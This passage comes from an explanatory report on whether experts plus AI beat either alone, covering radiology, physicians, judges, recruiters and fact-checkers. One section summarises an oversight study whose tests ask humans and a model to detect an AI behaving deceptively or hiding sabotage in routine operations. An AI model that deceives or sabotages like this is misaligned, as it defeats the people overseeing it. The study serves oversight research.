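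The department's figures satisfy only one of the two conditions. The radiologist kept her own answer in 170 disagreements, and the system was wrong in only 70 of those, so Human Correction fails. She switched to the system's answer in 110, and she had been wrong in 80 of those, so Algorithmic Correction holds. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always keeps an answer both parties gave, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the machine is the more accurate party, Human Correction alone determines whether complementarity occurs.

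The proof is mostly counting. By overruling the system, the radiologist corrected 70 of its mistakes but rejected 100 of its correct answers, so she got 30 fewer right than it did. A hospital therefore cannot use the conditions to predict a gain before trying the arrangement, but it can use them afterwards to find what went wrong, which here is under-reliance on the system.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer (simulated in several cases) and then decided. The first three columns below give the share of correct diagnoses, and the last two come from the paper's counts.

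| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Together | Doctors kept a correct answer when the machine was wrong | Doctors took the machine's correct answer when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
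| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Complementarity appeared in the last three tasks, where the doctors alone were at least slightly better than the machine. In the other four, the machine was better and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

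The counts do not fit that explanation very well. In the four failures, doctors who were right kept their answer at least 84% of the time when the machine was wrong. They lost accuracy because they relied on the machine too little, accepting its correct answer in at most 41% of the cases where they were wrong. The doctors in the ulcerative colitis study were just as reluctant to take advice but still came out ahead, because they were more accurate than the machine to begin with and so lost less by trusting themselves. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so it may depend heavily on which images the researchers chose.

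### What 106 experiments found

The pattern in these seven tasks also appears in a much larger set of studies. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If participants' scores have a spread of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points.

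| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in tasks of choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when people were better at the start | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the machine was better at the start | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

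People clearly did better with a machine than without one, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the combination did. Combining them produced a gain in creative tasks such as writing, but that estimate rests on only 34 results and the true gain could be zero. The difference between this gain and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that in creative work people supply the idea and the machine fills in the routine parts.

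Whether people or the machine did better alone made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. That would explain why people using the machine beat both the machine alone and unaided people on bird photographs, but scored below the machine alone on hotel reviews. But the experiments did not assign people to be better or worse than the machine, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible. Showing people explanations or the machine's confidence, which many researchers had hoped would help, made no significant difference.

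These results come from studies that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they cover older systems. About 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. They vary greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the machine's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the machine in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22) but far from significant.

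Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analyses the same studies, cites a survey of 124 experiments on human–AI decisions, only 6 of which told participants whether their decisions had been right. A radiologist who works with a system for a year and sees the biopsy results may do better than the average result in these experiments. The re-analysis cannot prove this, because studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

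A different procedure may also do better than giving people the machine's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested having a person and the machine judge each case separately, with a second person breaking the tie when they disagree. This was more accurate than advice in every dataset they examined, because people could not tell good advice from bad well enough. Where the machine is more accurate than the expert, though, beating advised experts is easier than beating the machine alone. In the department's test, the second radiologist would have to be right on more than 180 of the 280 disagreements for the procedure to beat the system alone. The first radiologist was right on 100 of them, and a colleague with the same training may well misread the same images.

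Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping involved even if she lowers overall accuracy. If the 70 mistakes that the department's radiologist corrected were missed cancers, and the 100 correct answers she overruled led only to extra scans, the hospital might accept 85% accuracy instead of 88%.

### A test with a general-purpose model

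Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for the same gains with a newer kind of system. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 20 times on each question and used its most frequent answer. They also recruited more than 420 people online, and three to five of them answered each question. The researchers collected confidence ratings from both the model and the people. They set aside one test on which the model was almost always right, used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence scores and set routing rules, and tested the rules on the other 952. A typical rule used the model's answer unless its confidence fell below a threshold, in which case it used the people's majority answer.

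The model alone got 68.9% right and the people 49.9%. The best rule got 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was small partly because the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The model was also often just as confident when wrong as when right, so the rules couldn't reliably identify that 8.9% and left at least 93% of the questions with the model.

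The researchers then tried to help people with the 122 questions on which the model was least confident. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just ahead of the model's 37.7%. Most of the rise came from questions the model got right, where people gained 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer shown even when the second was correct.

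In the other version, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in and passed the rest to people. This helped when a question consisted of separate parts. Splitting questions raised scores by 25 points on a test of understanding long texts, but lowered them by almost 42 on difficult science questions. It had no effect on detecting deception, because the model divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its smaller questions covered whether the AI in that conversation was behaving suspiciously.

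Xu and colleagues care about deception because they want people to be able to check that advanced AI systems do what they are supposed to, both in training and in use. An AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so a person who makes different mistakes could be valuable even if she is less accurate overall. They found some signs of such differences. In one test, people noticed manipulation between people while the model detected technical threats. In another, people spotted the familiar signs of fraud while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. But on the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

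They conclude that the main obstacle to useful human oversight is the difficulty of sending people the right cases and helping them catch the machine's mistakes, more than people's accuracy. They suggest looking for signals other than stated confidence, such as patterns in a model's internal activity that reveal when it is confidently wrong. The results support the conclusion about routing, since the rules captured less than half a point of the nearly nine available. It is much less clear how large the available gain would be in real oversight. The participants were not specialists, and experts might correct more of the model's errors, while a stronger model would leave fewer to correct. The three deception tests contributed only 184 of the 952 questions, enough to show that confidence was a poor guide but too few to estimate how much human checkers would add with a better one.

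## Find out how experts respond to machine advice

The radiologist in the department's test kept her own answer in 170 of the 280 disagreements, and the system was right in 100 of those 170. Before the department calls her stubborn, it should work out how much the system's output ought to have changed her estimate. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The calculation is easiest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on a nodule mean three chances of a nodule for every chance of a healthy lung, a probability of 75%.

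Suppose half of all patients like this one have a nodule, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The shadow that the radiologist sees is three times as common in patients with a nodule as in patients without one, so her evidence is worth 3 to 1. The system's evidence is worth 4 to 1. If the two are independent, she multiplies:

$$1 \times 3 \times 4 = 12$$

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92%. But if the system has already used everything she saw, its 4 to 1 is her 3 to 1 multiplied by new evidence worth only 4/3 to 1. The right answer is then 3 × 4/3 = 4 to 1, or 80%, so she should adopt the system's figure. In general, she should multiply her odds only by the part of the system's evidence that is new to her. If the shared part were worth 2 to 1, the answer would be 12 ÷ 2 = 6 to 1, or 86%.

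A radiologist can go wrong by neglecting the overlap or by giving the machine's evidence too little weight. If she gives it half weight, she treats evidence of 4 to 1 as if it were 2 to 1, because halving the logarithm of the odds takes their square root. The table shows what happens when she makes both mistakes.

| System's evidence | Right answer if independent of hers | Right answer if the system already used all of hers | Her answer with both mistakes |
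|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for a nodule | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 to 1 against a nodule | 43% | 20% | 60% |

When the system agrees with her, the mistakes partly cancel and she ends up close to the right answer. When it disagrees, both mistakes move her estimate towards her first opinion, and she reports that a nodule is probable when the evidence makes one unlikely.

Overlap can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the system has used all her evidence and still reaches odds of only 2 to 1 in favor of a nodule. Its other evidence must then, on balance, point against a nodule, so she should lower her estimate from 75% to 67%. If she treats the 2 to 1 as independent evidence, she raises it to 86%.

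### Radiologists with a good AI and no gain

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for these mistakes in 227 professional radiologists, recruited through companies that sell remote scan reading to hospitals. The radiologists used an interface like the ones they normally work with. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several chest conditions from the X-ray alone or from the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 250,000 labelled X-rays and had no access to the history, so the history was private information in the strict sense.

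Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the combined opinion of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. The results held up when the standard was built in several other ways.

The researchers ran the experiment in three forms, with 324 patient cases in all, according to a re-analysis of the data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). In the largest form, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read each of their patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the image. The last 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, which, according to the re-analysis, mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look. The researchers needed the same person's reading of the same patient with and without the AI to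 measure how a radiologist updates, so their estimates of the two mistakes come from only 68 of the 227 radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average, but showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was close to certain and got worse when it was in the middle range. The AI also helped them when they were unsure of their own reading and harmed them when they were confident, and these gains and losses cancelled out.

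Agarwal and colleagues prove that under-reliance alone wouldn't cause these losses, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Correlation neglect can cause them, as in the 2 to 1 example above. The model that best fitted the data included both mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, given the AI's prediction, the value of an accurate diagnosis and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's output. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, an assisted radiologist would have been the best choice for many more patients. The experiment is therefore evidence against giving experts a probability and expecting them to work out how to use it, but weaker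 evidence against assistance after months of practice.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; "DGP" is short for data-generating process), a later experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found the same under-reliance and compared it with the radiologists' data. Participants kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. According to the paper, if confident people hold on harder to their first view, misplaced confidence makes even an informative AI less valuable. Researchers who ran a fact-checking experiment, described in the next section, also blame overconfidence more than distrust of the machine.

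### The same evidence with an AI label

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used invented patients to control how informative the evidence was, which nobody controls in radiology. The study recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each read six short descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw one positive or negative result and answered again. For some physicians, chosen at random, the result came from a dipstick, a strip dipped in urine to check for signs of infection. For the rest, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records and the dipstick.

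The physicians read that either source detects 80% of infections and clears 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result is twice as common in infected patients (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is three times as common in uninfected patients (60% against 20%), so it divides the odds by three. A physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection should therefore move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one.

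Physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result and by about 11 after an AI result, or 41% less. Most of the gap came from physicians who barely reacted. Of those with the AI, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The other physicians responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick result.

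The doctors who ignored the AI did not differ from the others in age, gender or prescribing quality. They tended to work in clinics that used less technology, with more telephone consultations and fewer by email or video. When Huang and colleagues asked what had influenced them, they said they distrusted the tool or couldn't see how it worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but malpractice suits are almost unknown in Denmark, so doctors elsewhere might have answered differently.

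Some of this caution may be justified, because the AI result partly repeated information the physicians already had. They had read about each patient's other illnesses and current prescriptions before giving their first estimate, and the AI also used diagnoses and prescriptions. Its result should therefore change their estimates less than a dipstick result does, although Huang and colleagues argue that a perfect reasoner would react identically to both because they are equally accurate. But this overlap can't explain why a third of the physicians hardly changed their estimates while the others gave a positive AI result full weight.

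It also doesn't explain how they treated negative results. Physicians allowed for a negative result being stronger evidence than a positive one when they used the dipstick, but treated the two as equally strong when they used the AI. On average, their responses would have raised a 50% estimate to about 65% after a positive AI result and lowered it only to 35% after a negative one. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick helps to rule out an infection, and have no such rule for an AI. The mistake affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Physicians overall also prescribed more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, though that difference was borderline.

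In the second half of the experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result for each patient, and the two always agreed. Some physicians learned that the AI did not use the dipstick, while others learned that it did and saw a reminder under every dipstick result. By Bayes' rule, the second group should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less on average. But the two groups changed their estimates by almost exactly the same amount, and the margin of error excludes any difference larger than 3 points. In comparable low-risk cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions.

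The patients and the tool were invented, and the physicians had one session without feedback. The study is a discussion paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Still, physicians who prescribed more in the experiment tended to work in clinics that prescribe more for real infections, so the answers were not arbitrary. Correlation neglect has now appeared in two very different designs, with radiologists reading real images and family doctors reading invented cases.

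### Whether better AI makes people careless

The Danish physicians gave the machine too little weight. Managers often worry about the opposite, that people with a very good machine will stop paying attention. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this worry. In the model, checking a case takes effort but always gives the right answer, so a person checks only when the machine is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose the effort is equivalent to a fifth of the value of a correct decision. If the machine has a 75% chance of being right, the person checks and decides correctly. If it has an 85% chance, the person accepts its answer and is wrong 15% of the time, so the better machine leads to worse decisions.

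Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications to pick out candidates whose mathematical ability was above a set level. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters given an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before judging the 32 that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20. The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without AI.

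| AI | AI alone | Recruiters with it | Recommendations followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly put in more effort with the bad AI, spending one and a half times as long as with no AI, though the number of sections they opened in each application did not differ reliably. The effect on decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap between the good and bad AI could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On Dell'Acqua's other measure, a ten-point score that also rewards confidence in correct answers, recruiters with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher, at the edge of statistical significance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the bad AI, and they gained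 less than the others from the perfect AI because they overruled it more.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the usual reading of the experiment is backwards. The good AI alone would have scored 85%, about ten points better than any group of recruiters with an imperfect AI. On the figures in the table, recruiters with the good AI overruled it on roughly 26 applications in every 100, and it had been right on about 18 of those. They relied on it too little, and Collins would take them out of the task altogether. He also points out that recruiters were told the good AI had worked "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the bad one "well" with "some", so it is unclear whether accuracy or wording made people slow down. If it was the wording, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

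Collins's objection is convincing for this task, in which the recruiters had little or no private information. The applications came from the same survey data that engineers had used to build the algorithms. A recruiter who could telephone a referee would have information to add, so a drop in effort would do more harm. The experiment supports the claim that people spend less time on a case when they believe the machine is good, but it does not show that a firm should buy a worse machine.

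### Judges and managers who overrule

Experts who have private information can use it only if they are free to overrule the machine, so it matters whether they overrule it in the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this for judges in one US city who see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The selective labels problem arises here too, and the paper develops methods that account for it.

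Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose their overrides no better than if they had picked defendants at random. The remaining 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges are more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to very striking events.

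A court that looked only at the average would forbid overrides and lose what the best judges add. It could instead record each judge's overrides and their results, and try to let only the judges who override well continue. But it would need many overrides per judge to tell skill from luck, and until then it would be releasing and jailing people based on the decisions of judges whose skill it did not yet know.

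Hiring managers have the same problem. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. A manager may well notice something in an interview that the test misses, but on average these managers' exceptions did more harm than good. Meehl's broken leg cases do occur, but far less often than people appear to think.

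### What changes the response

Explanations are the remedy developers try most often. They made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and a more recent field experiment suggests a reason for concern. In the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Léonard Boussioux describes how experts and non-experts screened entries to a 2024 competition for ideas in global health, with and without AI. AI assistance improved the screening with or without explanations, and people who knew nothing about the subject reached conclusions like those of the experts when they had it. Written explanations made people significantly more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. The experts examined its suggestions more critically but mostly ended up agreeing with them, and they saved no time.

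Explanations that increase experts' agreement with an AI help only when experts rely on it too little, and they also increase agreement with wrong advice. This is a particular problem when the AI recommends rejecting an idea, because people rarely find out that a rejected idea would have worked.

Other changes to the display have done little better. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of showing clinicians an AI's prediction, including one that retrieves similar images for them to compare. When the AI was right, radiologists did best with the retrieved images. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy substantially with every display, though the cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Doctors who were not radiologists relied on the AI more, and its mistakes lowered their accuracy more.

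Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did worse when the AI gave middle-range probabilities, although in principle a probability should help because it contains more information than a yes or no. Partly for that reason, Huang and colleagues used a plain positive or negative. Their physicians then misjudged how strong each answer was, even though they had the accuracy figures. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the AI's cut-off so that both answers are equally strong. A tool that detected 70% of infections and cleared 70% of healthy patients would give evidence of 7 to 3 either way, which matches how the physicians reasoned. It would also miss 30% of infections instead of 20%, and nobody has tested whether better use of the result would make up for that.

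A designer could prevent double counting by hiding from the expert any evidence the machine has already used. More than three-quarters of the Danish physicians said that seeing the dipstick separately was important, so many of them would resent this. The alternative is to build the machine from information the expert doesn't have, as Amin and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

Many hospitals ask doctors to record their own view before they see the machine's. This preserves information that only the doctor has, and without it a hospital can't tell what the machine changed. But it doesn't prevent either mistake. Every physician in the Danish experiment gave an estimate first, and a third of those with the AI then stuck to it. Neither that experiment nor the radiology one compared doctors who recorded a view first with doctors who didn't, so they can't show whether writing down a view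 makes doctors more likely to stick to it.

Stronger incentives have also had disappointing results. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were all working for a bonus and still spent less time when the AI was good, although without a group that had no bonus he could not measure its effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who face partisan elections and so have far more at stake. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who committed misconduct before trial changed little, so public pressure made the judges follow this advice more often without making them better at using it.

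The pressure may come from the recommendation itself. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's interpretation is that recommendations change how much blame judges risk. A judge who releases a defendant against advice is exposed if the defendant offends, while one who followed a recommendation can point to it. If so, adding a recommended action to a risk score can change judges' decisions even when the underlying prediction is identical.

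Experts respond differently to machine advice as they gain experience using it at work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year, though some radiologists still rejected half the flags and others almost none.

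The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had grown tired of overriding it. Follow-up scans offer a partial check on the opposite kind of disagreement, in which a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong. Others may have been right about a clot that treatment then dissolved, and only an independent review of the original scans could show which diagnoses were wrong.

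## Divide the cases between expert and machine

Since radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing a good AI's probabilities, the department could instead send each image to a radiologist or to the AI. It can't use overall accuracy to decide where each image should go, because the AI is much more accurate than the radiologists on some images and less accurate on others.

Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, who worked on that radiology experiment, have since joined Alexander Wolitzky to develop a rule for dividing cases. The August 2026 version of their paper also estimates how the division changes when a much stronger model replaces the one they tested.

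### A rule for each probability

Suppose the machine's probabilities are calibrated, so that when it gives a 10% probability of a nodule, reporting a healthy lung is right 90% of the time. If it gives a nodule probability $x$, the machine alone is right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$.

The rule compares $\max\{x, 1-x\}$ with $V(x)$, the chance that a person who sees the probability $x$ decides correctly. The department would measure $V(x)$ by showing radiologists the system's probabilities on images with known answers and counting how often they are right at each probability. $V(x)$ therefore reflects everything that affects their decisions, including what they notice in the image, how far they trust the system and how hard they look. Under the rule, the department automates a case when $\max\{x, 1-x\}$ is greater than $V(x)$ and otherwise gives it to a radiologist. The figures below are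 invented.

| System's probability of a nodule | System alone is right | Radiologist who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 88% | system |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | radiologist |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | system |

Of every 100 images at 95%, the system gets seven more right than the radiologists would, but at 60% it gets 12 fewer right.

A radiologist who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the system, so the rule would automate nothing. The rule automates cases only where radiologists make poor use of the machine's probability, and it does not account for the cost of their time.

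Accuracy also gives a missed nodule and a false alarm the same weight. In the last row, 10 of every 100 images show a nodule, and the system misses all 10. Suppose the radiologists miss 4 and raise 10 false alarms. They make more mistakes, 14 against 10, but if a missed nodule is as bad as five false alarms, their mistakes are as bad as 30 false alarms and the system's are as bad as 50. The radiologists should then keep these images. The method still works if the department replaces accuracy with a score that gives worse mistakes more weight.

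The main assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on $x$. A display of 50% could mean that the system has no information about any of the images, or that it can classify every image with certainty, half with a nodule and half without, but the display combines the two groups. The method assumes that people are equally accurate in both situations. That fails if the radiologist sees exactly what the system sees, because she would be guessing in the first situation and always right in the second. Where the assumption roughly holds, the department can measure $V(x)$ once and predict how any division of the cases would perform.

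### Fact-checkers working with GPT-4o

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. They used about 42,000 statements drawn from Wikipedia, 65% of which annotators had labelled true and the rest false. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

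In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements after being shown GPT-4o's probability that each was true. They got 73.5% right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it gave 50%.

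The researchers used these results to estimate $V(x)$ and to predict the accuracy of five arrangements. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each arrangement. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the machine decided as zero.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
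| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the machine | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the machine, who did better than predicted. This is probably because the statements GPT-4o is confident about are also slightly easier for people, so accuracy does not depend on $x$ alone.

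The best arrangement beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points. Most of that gain came from people deciding the doubtful cases, and very little from showing them the machine's advice. Advice raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points when they decided every case, but by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, once the machine had taken the confident cases. The machine's probabilities for the remaining cases all lay between 33% and 69%, a range that gives a person little information. An organisation in this position could leave out the advice display and lose almost no accuracy.

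The display matters more if people must decide every case. People who saw 24% were right 73% of the time, and people who saw 81% were right 79% of the time. If the display had merged equal numbers of these cases and shown about 52% for all of them, accuracy would have been about 63% instead of 76%. The three-level display worked as well as exact probabilities because it kept these groups separate. The researchers estimate that exaggerating the machine's confidence to make people follow it more would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value, but lower it to 73.3% once they learned to discount them.

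The researchers also built a statistical rule that combined each person's stated probability with the machine's. The rule was right on 75.3% of statements and the people on 73.3%, so at least 7.7% of the people's errors came from combining the evidence badly. The true share could be higher, because people may have known things that their stated probability did not capture. The rule was barely more accurate than the best arrangement in the table, so collecting people's opinions and merging them with the machine's would have gained very little.

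Most of the faulty updating came from overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In a simulation, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the weight they gave the machine raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Whatever the reason, the department can't use the fact-checkers' $V(x)$ and must measure its own radiologists.

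### What a stronger model leaves for people

Because $V(x)$ describes people and not the machine, the researchers could estimate the effect of a better model without a new experiment. They collected probabilities for 5,000 of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and combined them with the $V(x)$ from the first stage.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
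| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the best division beats the machine alone by 2.3 points with GPT-4o and by 0.4 points with Sol. With Sol, people decide about 139 of every 1,000 statements but add only about four correct answers, or one for every 35 statements they check. At 45 seconds a statement, each extra correct answer takes about 26 minutes of work. That could be worthwhile in medicine but not on a social media site.

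Letting people decide every case with the machine's advice now looks much worse than it did. With GPT-4o, this was slightly better than using the machine alone, but with Sol it is 3.4 points worse. An organisation that introduced AI as an adviser in 2024 and has since only upgraded the model could have gone from a small gain to a clear loss.

These estimates assume that $V(x)$ stays the same when the machine changes, which is doubtful here. GPT-4o had no internet access, while participants reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, so when GPT-4o was unsure, a web search could often settle the question. Sol had already searched, so the statements it was unsure about are probably ones that a search does not settle, and people would do worse on them than $V(x)$ implies. But the participants were amateurs in a single session, and professional fact-checkers might do better at every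 probability. Nobody has yet run the experiment with Sol.

The researchers also examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key's label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5% instead of 14%. The same labels also counted some correct human answers as mistakes, so a difference of 0.4 points is too small to show whether people still add anything. Requiring Sol to state its probabilities as numbers may also have understated its ability, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5% when the researchers questioned it that way. Web search could have inflated Sol's accuracy by giving Sol access to the labelled statements.

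### Learning which cases to pass on

The rule uses only the machine's probability, so it can miss differences between cases that the machine gives the same probability. Suppose the system gives 85% to 100 images of lungs with old scars and 100 images without, and is calibrated on both groups. Radiologists are right on 95% of the scarred lungs and 75% of the others. Their average is also 85%, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other, and either would get 170 of the 200 images right. If the radiologists took the scarred lungs and the system took the rest, they would get 180 right.

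*Learning to defer*, also called algorithmic triage, is a way to find such patterns automatically. Developers train the machine on cases for which they have both the true answer and an expert's answer. For each case, the machine either answers or passes the case to the expert, and training minimises the total error:

$$\Pr(\text{machine decides and is wrong}) + \Pr(\text{expert decides and is wrong})$$

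Training can then focus on cases where the expert is weak, because the machine doesn't need to be good at cases it will pass on. But developers need experts' answers to a large set of cases, and should retrain the machine when the experts or the kinds of case change.

Agarwal and colleagues criticise this approach for treating the expert's accuracy as fixed. If the machine automatically accepts the statements most likely to be true, people learn that more of what reaches them is false, and they judge it differently. The researchers considered having GPT-4o accept every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true and pass on the rest without its probabilities. The triage method, which uses people's earlier accuracy on those remaining statements, predicts that they would get 61.2% right, while $V(x)$ predicts 65.3%. The researchers did not test this arrangement, so the gap shows only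 how much the choice of method can change the prediction.

### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues tested a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and the machine judge each case separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. Across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, this was 0.2 to 6.6 points more accurate than giving people the machine's advice. The pooled gain was about 4.5 points.

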